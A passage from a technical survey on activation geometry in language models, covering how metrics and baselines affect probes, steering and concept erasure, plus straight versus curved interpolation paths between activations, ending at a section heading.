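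When an invertible matrix A is applied to every activation, a displacement v becomes Av, while a probe's weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to keep its scores the same. For example, let v and w both be (1, 1), and let A double the first coordinate. The displacement becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1). The displacement still raises the score by 2, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors drops from 1 to 0.8, so they no longer point the same way.

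Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that leave them intact.

| Allowed changes | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible A and any shift | Straight lines, means, the dimension of a subspace, whether two subspaces meet |
| Rotation or reflection, one common scale factor, and a shift | Also angles between directions, and the ranking of directions by variance |
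| Rotation or reflection, and a shift | Also lengths, distances and the size of an intervention |

The four versions of the hypothesis can be stated without angles or lengths, but much of the evidence for them depends on these. A researcher might estimate a direction from a difference of means, compare it with another by cosine similarity, and then choose a steering strength by its length. The conclusion then depends on a metric, even though estimating the direction didn't require one. Yao and colleagues also prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn probes into non-zero displacements consistently under every invertible A. Some researchers add a probe's weights to an activation, and they are therefore relying on a metric.

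### Where the architecture decides

The analyst can't always choose which changes of coordinates to allow. An attention head scores how relevant one word is to another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 3, these dot products stay the same, and so does the model's output. But the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The angles between keys therefore depend on which of several equivalent parameterizations we use. Many models rotate queries and keys to mark word positions, which rules out some of these changes but still allows a different scale factor for each pair of coordinates.

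KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, can therefore discard different keys in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two keys by the mean squared change in attention scores when one replaces the other. The rescaling doesn't change this distance, because the distance depends on how the model uses the keys.

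The same rescaling does not affect the residual stream, so it is no reason to reject angles there. One could also object that a trained model has one particular set of weights, and that its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but they would want evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone generalizes from them.

### Removing a direction

Projecting out a direction seems to involve no choices once we know the direction. Take h = (3, 1) and remove u = (1, 0). The usual formula subtracts from h the multiple ⟨u, h⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩ of u, where ⟨ , ⟩ is an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. With the ordinary inner product, ⟨u, h⟩ = 3 and ⟨u, u⟩ = 1, which leaves (0, 1). Now use an inner product with 1s on the diagonal of its matrix and 0.5 off it:

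⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + 0.5(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁).

Then ⟨u, h⟩ = 3.5 while ⟨u, u⟩ is still 1, so we are left with (−0.5, 1). Each result is perpendicular to u under the inner product used to compute it.

The formula also treats zero as the point where the concept is absent. If we measure from a mean of (2, 0) instead, we subtract only the part of h − (2, 0) that lies along u.

| Inner product | Measured from zero | Measured from the mean (2, 0) |
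|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Off-diagonal entries of 0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |

In all four cases the activation moves along the same straight line, and only the stopping point differs. The direction determines the path, and the metric and reference point together determine the baseline. If the output equals the first coordinate, the measured effect of the concept would be 3, 3.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the case.

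### A metric from word meanings

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing the metric by what concepts mean. They study the final layer, where a language model computes each word's logit as the dot product of the activation λ and a vector γ for that word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

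λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)),

and the difference between the two word vectors acts as a probe for gender.

If we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ, all the logits stay the same. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it gives no reason to trust ordinary angles in this layer. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) explains that the converse also holds under a mild condition. If two models with final layers of the same size give exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their final activations. Nearly equal probabilities are not enough, because a model trained to imitate another's probabilities can match them closely and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the original.

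Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. It also converts a probe for one concept into a steering direction that doesn't change the others. Suppose the probe for "female" is (1, 0) and the probe for "French" is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both scores by 1. An inner product under which the probes are perpendicular turns (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −1), and adding (1, −1) raises only the score for "female".

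To estimate this inner product, they assume that knowing the value of one concept for a randomly chosen vocabulary word barely helps predict the value of a separable concept. They define the inner product using the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular still leaves one free number per dimension, and they choose these numbers only to get the simplest form. Changing the numbers affects only the lengths of the steering vectors for the concepts that determine the inner product, but it can change the directions of the steering vectors for other concepts.

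In tests on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much more than differences between random words did, for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. After "Long live the", adding enough of the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. As steering strength increased, the log-odds for the target concept changed steadily while those for other concepts stayed flat. Log-odds are linear in the final activation, so plotting them against steering strength had to give straight lines, and the informative part is the slopes.

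The near-zero slopes and near-right angles found for unrelated concepts may have little to do with meaning. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha and colleagues report that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can make them more so. The causal inner product is still a clearly stated choice, but the angles it produces are weak evidence that the model itself keeps unrelated concepts orthogonal.

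Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that no fixed inner product is enough, because the effect of a step in the final layer on the probabilities can depend on where the step starts. They describe two equally natural "straight" paths, one straight in the activation λ and the other in the average word vector that the model predicts. Suppose a model has only three words, and one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.64, "Berlin" 0.04 and "the" 0.32, while another context swaps the first two. Halfway along the first path, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so "the", which is fairly likely in both contexts, becomes more likely than in either. Halfway along the second, they are the plain averages, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The paper calls both paths geodesics, although neither is a shortest path under a metric.

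Since a probe belongs with the predicted average rather than the activation, the new method adds it there. This changes the target concept while disturbing the rest of the distribution as little as possible, provided that the concept's probabilities factor out from the others. In the language model Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering from plain verbs to third-person verbs temporarily gave a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to". The new method moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

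### LEACE and the mean

*LEACE* (2023) takes the metric and the reference point from the data. Its goal is to erase a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. The paper proves that a linear classifier trained with any convex loss, such as logistic regression, does no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. For a concept with two values, the method becomes

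h − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v],

where v is the difference of means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of the activations. This is the projection from the worked example, with μ as the reference point and Σ⁻¹ as the inner product. If the two coordinates have equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, LEACE gives (−0.5, 1) for a mean of zero and (1.5, 1) for a mean of (2, 0).

Erasure requires only that movement along v cancel the difference of means, so we are free to choose the flat surface onto which we project the activations. Projecting at right angles takes each point to the nearest place on a given surface, but another surface may allow a smaller change overall. The surface that allows the smallest change depends on the correlations between coordinates. The same surface is best whichever inner product we use to measure the size of the change. In the two-valued case, this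 is because the optimal erasure moves every activation along v, and a different inner product multiplies the lengths of all such moves by the same factor.

The formula also gives the same erased state after any invertible linear change of coordinates and any shift, because v, μ and Σ change along with the activations. Ordinary projection lacks this property. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection coincides with LEACE if the activations have zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. LEACE still depends on the dataset, which determines the mean and covariance.

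The choice of erasure method can change a conclusion about how much a model relies on a concept. *LEACE* removes information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, this raises the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, SAL, which has no term for the mean and does not adjust for correlations, raises it to 3.24. Erasing random directions has no visible effect. Using SAL alone would have made the model's reliance on parts of speech look nearly two and a half times as large.

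In BERT, the choice of erasure method even changed where the concept seemed to matter. Removing one probe direction after another erased 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE erased 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11.

Making the class means equal does not remove all information about the class. If a coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often for one class and 2 or −2 for the other, both means are 0, but the coordinate's square identifies the class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erasure with nonlinear classifiers. Means that are equal over a whole dataset can also differ within parts of it. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, the gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations,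 the gap rose to 0.158.

### Linear encoding and linear use

A concept that lies exactly along one direction may still enter the rest of the computation nonlinearly. Suppose h₁ is 1 for a third-person singular subject and 0 otherwise, and h₂ is 1 for the present tense and 0 otherwise. An English verb usually takes "-s" only when both are 1, so a later layer might compute F = h₁·h₂. Both concepts are linear in the activation, and a probe can read either one. But the mixed derivative of F with respect to h₁ and h₂ isn't zero, so the attributions still depend on the path. Steering along h₁ also changes the verb only in the present tense.

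The final layer is an exception because log-odds are linear there, so all paths give the same attributions and only the baseline matters. The probability of a single word is not linear, because it depends on the logits of all the other words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theoretical results of Park, Choe and Veitch apply only to this layer, where the path matters least, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in middle layers.

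A model may also fail to use a concept that a probe can read. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that language models encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. The BERT experiment is consistent with this, since probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers than the one where erasing them did the most damage. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that whether information counts as usable depends on what the later layers can do with it. Using a linear probe makes only one of the possible assumptions about what those layers can do.

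Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show how easy the readout test can be to pass. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 random features. They then tested DINOv3, a trained vision model, on artificial scenes with known object positions. A linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. Training adds structure related to position, but most of the representation varies in other ways. These figures don't show whether the model uses the positions, since later layers could rely on a direction with little variance.

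### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are linear, from a weak version, that some are. Known nonlinear features refute the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its supporters can always say that a nonlinear feature is not one of those the hypothesis covers.

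A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. Results also depend on the dataset. The GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and less than 30% in a larger one.

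Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim name a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset. A feature is linearly represented at that place if some linear predictor of it has an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in the output. This makes individual claims falsifiable and separates encoding a feature from using it.

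It doesn't make the tests demanding, though. The untrained network in the simulation would pass the encoding test. The result of the test of use depends on the intervention. When the intervention projects out a direction, the result depends on the metric and the reference point, as the four different answers for (3, 1) show. Yao and colleagues fill part of this gap by requiring researchers to state which object they estimated and which changes of coordinates their conclusion holds under.

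Linear methods often work, which is a reason to use them even without believing the hypothesis in general. A steering vector that reliably changes a model's answers is useful whatever the geometry, and Lee and colleagues accept such findings as observations about particular models and data. But if nobody has tried a nonlinear alternative, a linear method's success does not show that it was the right method. Park, Nief and colleagues also describe linear methods as often brittle and usually less effective than fine-tuning the model.

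Another argument for linear methods is that nonlinear ones can fit too much. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) looks for maps that match a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. Nonlinear maps fitted almost perfectly at every stage of the network's training, so their success was little evidence of what the network had learned. The scores of linear maps followed the network's performance more closely. The researchers were inclined to count this in favour of the linear hypothesis but could not formally justify doing so. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves.

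## The midpoint between two activations: straight lines in high dimensions

Every point on a straight path between two activations is a weighted average of the two. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the average of two typical activations can be very untypical, even if the model encodes every concept along a direction. The network's gradients there may have little to do with how it responds to real inputs.

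### Why averages are short

If the 4,096 entries of a vector are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared length, or squared norm, is a sum of 4,096 squares, each 1 on average. The sum is therefore about 4,096, with a standard deviation of only about 90 because high and low values largely offset each other. The norm is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so almost all such vectors lie in a thin shell around the origin. This effect is called concentration of norm.

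Each coordinate of the midpoint between two of these vectors has a variance of 1/2 instead of 1, so the midpoint's norm is about 64/√2, or 45. That is about 26 standard deviations below the usual norm, so a single draw would practically never produce a vector that short.

The same calculation works without normal distributions. If two vectors a and b have norm R and cosine similarity c, the squared norm of (a + b)/2 is (R² + R² + 2cR²)/4, so

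norm of the midpoint = R√((1 + c)/2).

The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal norm has 71% of that norm, and the midpoint of two with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has 95%. A straight path therefore stays close to the sphere only if its endpoints are similar. High dimension makes this less likely for unrelated random vectors, because it makes them nearly perpendicular. This contradicts the argument by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, that most straight paths between activations stay close to a sphere because the space has so many dimensions.

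### What real activations have in common

Real activations are usually more similar to each other than random vectors are, because they share a large common component. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in many networks a few dimensions take large values on every input. The Gaussian calculation therefore describes a limiting case rather than a trained network.

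The common component also determines the size of a mean baseline. The squared norm of a mean is the average dot product over all pairs of activations. If the activations all have norm R and their average cosine similarity is c, the mean of a large dataset has norm R√c.

| Similarity | Norm of the midpoint | Norm of the mean of many activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% of R | close to 0 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 71% |
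| 0.8 | 95% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 97% |

A mean baseline therefore always has a smaller norm than the activations it averages. In the Gaussian case it is almost the same as a zero baseline, but when the activations have a similarity of 0.95, its norm is close to that of a typical activation.

The midpoint's norm can look normal and still be misleading, because part of it comes from the mean activation, which carries no information about the particular input. Once the mean is subtracted, the activations of two unrelated inputs are roughly perpendicular, so their midpoint is only about 71% as far from the mean as a real activation, whatever their original similarity. If that similarity was 0.8, the midpoint has 95% of the usual norm but still only 71% of the usual distance from the mean. The mean itself is at distance zero, which makes it a candidate for "no information" in ablation but also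 unlike any real activation.

### A path from zero through a normalization layer

Norm matters to a language model partly because its layers normalize their inputs. A common version divides an activation x by √(m + ε), where m is the average of its squared coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose m is 1 at the actual activation and ε is 10⁻⁵. On the straight path from zero, the activation at time t is tx, and the normalized vector is

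(t / √(t² + ε)) · x.

The factor in front of x reaches half its final value at t = 0.0018 and 99% of it at t = 0.022, so 99% of the change in the normalized vector happens in the first 2.2% of the path.

A numerical integral with few steps can misestimate this change. If we divide the path into ten equal intervals and take the slope at the middle of each, the first slope is at t = 0.05, and the sum recovers less than 1% of the change. If we take the slope at the start of each interval, the first is at t = 0, where the vector changes 316 times as fast as it does on average, and the sum is about 32 times too large. It takes roughly 240 equal steps to come within 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output, which would reveal the error.

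Using more steps corrects the numerical error, but even the exact attributions are strange. Consider an activation with two coordinates, (1, 1), and let the output be the first coordinate after normalization, which rises from 0 to almost exactly 1. The exact attributions from zero are 3.72 to the first coordinate and −2.72 to the second, which is negative because raising the second coordinate increases the divisor. Approximating these attributions with slopes at the midpoints of ten intervals gives 2.14 and −2.13. If we reduce ε to 10⁻⁶, the exact attributions become 4.30 and −3.30, although the output at (1, 1) barely changes. Attributions from zero therefore depend partly on ε, a constant that engineers added for numerical safety.

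A mean baseline avoids the problem if the activations are similar enough. At a similarity of 0.8, the path starts at 89% of the usual norm, so the divisor changes only slightly along it.

These figures are exact only when the output is computed directly from the activation through one normalization layer. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries the activation past each block, as the equations in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) show. Suppose an early block normalizes its input tx and adds a vector h to the stream. Once t passes 0.022, h barely changes, but the next layer normalizes tx + h, whose direction keeps changing as t grows. Later layers can therefore spread the change over more of the path.

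### Inside the hull and outside it

A point is usually said to lie between real activations if it is in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. In a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting inside the hull is interpolation, which may seem safe, and predicting outside it is extrapolation, which may seem risky.

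Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of a realistic dataset. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost surely lies outside the hull when d is large and there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d earlier points. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that the number of samples needed also grows at least exponentially with d for several other distributions.

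Concentration of norm explains why a new point tends to fall outside the convex hull of the old ones. If the data lie in a thin shell, they are close to a sphere, and no point on a sphere is an average of other points on the same sphere. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point about high-dimensional data in general, since most of its mass lies near the boundary.

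The problem remains even if the data lie on a curve or another low-dimensional surface. Balestriero and colleagues simulated points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through a higher-dimensional space, and the number of samples needed still grew exponentially. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data.

The ImageNet classifier ResNet18 represents each photograph with 512 activations. When 10 of these were chosen at random, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the convex hull of a million training photographs. With 20 activations the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Adding coordinates can move a point out of the hull but never back in, so practically all test photographs lie outside it in the full space, even though they are ordinary photographs on which such classifiers work.

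A point outside the hull can still be meaningful to a network. A unit that computes a weighted sum of the activation responds only to movement in one direction. If its values on the training data ranged from −5 to 5, a new activation that gives it a value of 3 is ordinary for that unit, wherever the activation lies in the other directions. The 90% figure for 10 coordinates is consistent with this, since a new photograph is usually well within the range of the data when we look at only a few coordinates at a time.

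A point inside the hull isn't necessarily typical of real activations either. The midpoint of two real activations is in the hull by definition, even in the Gaussian case, where its norm is 26 standard deviations too small. The hull therefore contains every point on a straight path between the activations of two old inputs, even though it excludes those of nearly all new inputs. Researchers have to run the network on the points along the path to find out whether it can handle them.

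### Plateaus and a jump

In 2024, Janiak and colleagues studied straight lines between activations in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts, A and B, and recorded each prompt's activation at the last word after the first layer. They then ran the model on prompt A 50 times, each time replacing its recorded activation with a different point on the straight line from A's activation to B's, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its original value.

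For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference in score between "quiet" and "a", the model's top predictions for the two prompts, followed a similar curve. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

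The jump appeared across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The curves became sharper as models grew and as training progressed, and they were almost straight in models with random weights. Janiak and colleagues conclude that training divides activation space into "stable regions" with sharp boundaries. The path between two dissimilar prompts seemed to cross one such boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units switched sign along the way. The team saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

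On such a path, most of the integrated gradients attribution comes from the jump. The slope at either end is nearly zero, as in the flat function that first motivated the method, so a single slope measured at an endpoint would miss the effect. Ten evenly spaced slopes can also miss a jump that spans less than a tenth of the path. Even an exact integral divides the credit using the slopes at one crossing point, halfway between two inputs. A curved path could cross the same boundary elsewhere and divide the same total differently.

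Three steps were enough in the circuit experiments on GPT-2 small, but those experiments used closely matched sentences, which are more like the pair with "mist" and "dust". The curves of Janiak and colleagues also show change as a share of the total, so a straight line for similar prompts may represent a very small absolute change.

### Does the jump come from the shorter norm?

Activations in the middle of a straight path have smaller norms than those at its ends, which could explain the jump. Later experiments avoid this problem by rotating an activation towards another direction while keeping its norm constant. If the two activations have equal norms, the rotation passes through the same directions as the straight line, and the paths differ only in the norms of the activations along them and in how quickly the direction changes.

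The plateaus remain when the norm is held constant. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer of six models and measured the effect in the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect in all six, including Gemma-2-9B, which suggests that the earlier exception may not apply to every Gemma model or every method.

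They also asked whether some directions disturb the model more than others. They obtained candidate concept directions for wealth, gender, languages and so on from differences between the average activations of matched prompts. Then they rotated activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the activation left its plateau. They model the response to a change with components v₁ and v₂ along the two directions as a function of

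w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ,

where w₁ and w₂ measure how sensitive the model is to each direction. If p is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, a mixture leaves the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to go further.

The exponent was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random directions and for the directions in which activations vary most. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, it was 2.40. If the model is equally sensitive to both concepts, a path that changes them evenly therefore has to go about 6% further, measured by the sine of the angle, than a rotation towards one concept alone. This effect is small but consistent across models.

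Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere, and theory predicts that the model should suppress small disturbances while letting real features through. An exponent above 2 is consistent with that theory, though it doesn't show that the directions they tested are the model's own features.

### Barriers between real activations

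In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real activations with artificial ones. They drew a circle around the origin through two activations, passed every point on it through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. The layers pull neighbouring points together where this speed is low and push them apart where it is high.

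They first tried straight lines but found them difficult to use. A block that normalizes its input responds only to the direction of a very long vector. Far out along a line, that direction barely changes, so the block adds nearly the same constant to every point.

In versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each real activation lay in a region of low speed, called a basin, and a barrier of high speed separated pairs of real activations. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance also lay in a region of low speed, but generally had no barrier between them. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an accuracy score (AUROC) of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

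The result means that correcting a midpoint's length doesn't make it an ordinary activation. The artificial activations match the real ones in mean and covariance, and so in typical norm and similarity, yet the model's layers treat the space between them differently. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found something similar for activations built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write activations as sums of a few directions. Only the real activations had plateaus around them.

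Barriers also matter for steering, which in this picture works by moving an activation from one basin into another. In one example, Finlayson and colleagues moved a single activation at the start of Llama's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the basin for refusals, and the model refused to answer. In a larger test, they steered English text towards Chinese at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each activation, their adaptive method chooses a steering strength that moves it to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. The table shows the results on 10,000 tokens of web text. The best fixed strength was found using separate text from Wikipedia.

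| Steering strength | Next token is Chinese | Next token is clearly not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of the two means, unscaled | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen with hindsight | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from tuning the fixed strength, which requires no knowledge of basins. The adaptive method still closes about 40% of the remaining gap in Chinese tokens without testing strengths on labelled examples, which is good evidence that the basins affect the model's behaviour. A straight steering direction can therefore also be useful even when some points along it are not, provided the activation stops in the right place.

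### Moving to a place or adding a direction

Instead of adding a direction, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, move the activation part of the way towards a particular location. They divide activation space into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre μ and a few directions in which activations within it tend to vary. The centres correspond to themes such as films or emotions. To steer an activation x towards a theme, they use a point on the straight path from x to the centre:

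(1 − α)x + αμ.

One experiment compared interpolating from x towards a region's centre μ with adding αμ to x, using 100 regions at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the theme and how fluent it was. The combined score, taken at the best strength for each region, averaged 0.24 for interpolating and 0.124 for adding. For features from a sparse autoencoder, adding scored higher, at 0.195 compared with 0.177 for interpolating.

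Shafran and colleagues explain the first result by saying that a centre is an absolute position, so adding it as though it were a displacement makes little sense. But the two operations are more alike than this suggests. For any strength α,

x + αμ = (1 + α) · [x/(1 + α) + αμ/(1 + α)],

and the expression in brackets is a point on the straight path from x to μ. Adding the centre therefore reaches the same directions as interpolating but produces a longer vector. With a similarity of 0.8 between activations, x + μ has 1.84 times the usual norm, while the midpoint of x and μ has 92% of it. A normalization layer that reads the activation directly hardly notices the difference. Later blocks do, because what they add to the residual stream is small compared with an activation that is much too long. The advantage of interpolation may therefore come from keeping the norm near its usual value, and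 partly from which strengths the researchers tried.

The reversed result for sparse-autoencoder features is weak evidence. The drop, which the paper describes as sharp, is only 0.018, while the spread between features is about 0.2. The strengths were also not comparable. By the same identity, interpolating with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 gives the same directions as adding at strengths from 0.4 to 2.3, but the additive tests on these features used strengths up to 100.

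### A straight path that stayed usable

The clearest evidence for straight paths comes from a model that answers questions about photographs. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) added strong noise to photographs, which reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions from 65.6% to 50.8%. For 200 samples, they then moved the activation of each part of the noisy image in a straight line towards its value on the clean image. They did this at three depths of the image encoder and at the layer that passes the image to the language model.

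Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the distance travelled, at all four places, and never fell below the accuracy on noisy images. If the model could not use activations from the middle of the path, accuracy should have dipped or stalled there. Piórczyński and colleagues conclude that the path stays within the region the model can use, at least for this model and this kind of noise. They infer this from accuracy and did not directly measure whether the intermediate activations resemble real ones.

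The steady rise in average accuracy could occur even if the model did not respond linearly on each photograph. If 30 answers each changed from wrong to right at a sharp boundary, and these boundaries were spread evenly along the path, the average would rise in a straight line. So the experiment is compatible with the plateaus in language models, and the absence of a dip is more informative than the steady rise.

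The endpoints probably also matter. Both activations come from the same part of the same photograph, so they are likely to be more similar than activations from two unrelated prompts. If so, the midpoint formula predicts little loss of norm.

Other corrections in the same study had less closely matched targets. Adjusting the mean and spread of the noisy activations to match those of clean images recovered at most 15% of the lost accuracy, averaged over 15 kinds of image damage. Piórczyński and colleagues also trained a linear regression on matched pairs to predict each clean activation from its noisy version, but using its predictions lowered accuracy at most layers. Such a regression predicts the average of all the clean activations that fit the noisy one, and averaging shrinks the details on which they differ, as it does in a mean baseline. The straight path to the photograph's own clean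 activation keeps those details, which suggests that a baseline from a closely matched input is safer than an average, even when both paths are straight.

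## Days of the week: straight and curved paths through a language model's concepts

Suppose a language model's activations for the seven days of the week lie at equal intervals around a circle. Monday and Thursday are then 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight path between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre (cos 77° ≈ 0.22). The centre is the average of all seven days, so the straight path between two definite answers passes close to a state that favours no day. The curved path through Tuesday and Wednesday follows the circle and stays a full radius from the centre.

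In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's activation from one day of the week to another along two paths, a straight line and a curve fitted to real activations, and recorded how the predicted day changed along each. They call moving along the curve manifold steering.

### One curve for activations, another for outputs

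Wurgaft and colleagues asked the model 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?", one for each combination of a starting day and a number from one to seven. For each question, they recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, with about three layers remaining. They then averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer. For example, the average for Wednesday included the questions about two days after Monday and three days after Sunday.

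They reduced the activations to the 64 directions with the most variation and joined the seven averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through given points. The spline closes into a loop for weekdays and months but stays open for letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

The second curve describes the model's answers. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words together. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged these by answer, took square roots and fitted another spline. They measured the distance between two outputs p and q as

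(1/√2) · ‖√p − √q‖,

the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no possible answer.

They made three comparisons. First, they checked whether distances between activations match distances along the output curve. Second, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path, let the model finish its computation, and added up each output's distance to the nearest point on the output curve. Third, they worked in reverse by choosing a sequence of outputs along the output curve, searching for activations that produce it, and checking whether those activations follow the activation curve.

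| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from natural outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Deviation from natural outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match with the activation curve (R²), path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
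| Match with the activation curve (R²), straight path | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The curved path did better in every comparison. Along curved paths, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along straight paths, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

These jumps suggest that the days also differ in directions outside the plane of the circle, where the midpoint of Monday and Thursday has little in common with Tuesday. If the days lay on a flat circle and the nearest day determined the answer, the chord from Monday to Thursday would still produce Tuesday and Wednesday, each for about 14% of the way.

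Each deviation is a sum over 50 points, and the weekday deviations are small in absolute terms. The deviation at each point is the negative logarithm of the overlap between two outputs, so the straight path's total of 0.93 corresponds to a typical overlap of 98% with the nearest natural output, compared with 99% for the curved path. For ages, the typical overlap is 76% for the straight path and 90% for the curved path. The overlap may be lower than these averages around the middle of the path.

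Straight paths also replaced the whole activation, while curved paths replaced only the part in the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest. This may not matter for weekdays, because the activations from the 49 questions can differ from one another in at most 48 independent directions. If the 64 directions came from those questions alone, they captured every difference. The ages task has 909 questions, so 64 directions may miss some differences, which makes the two methods harder to compare.

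### Three metrics, three shortest paths

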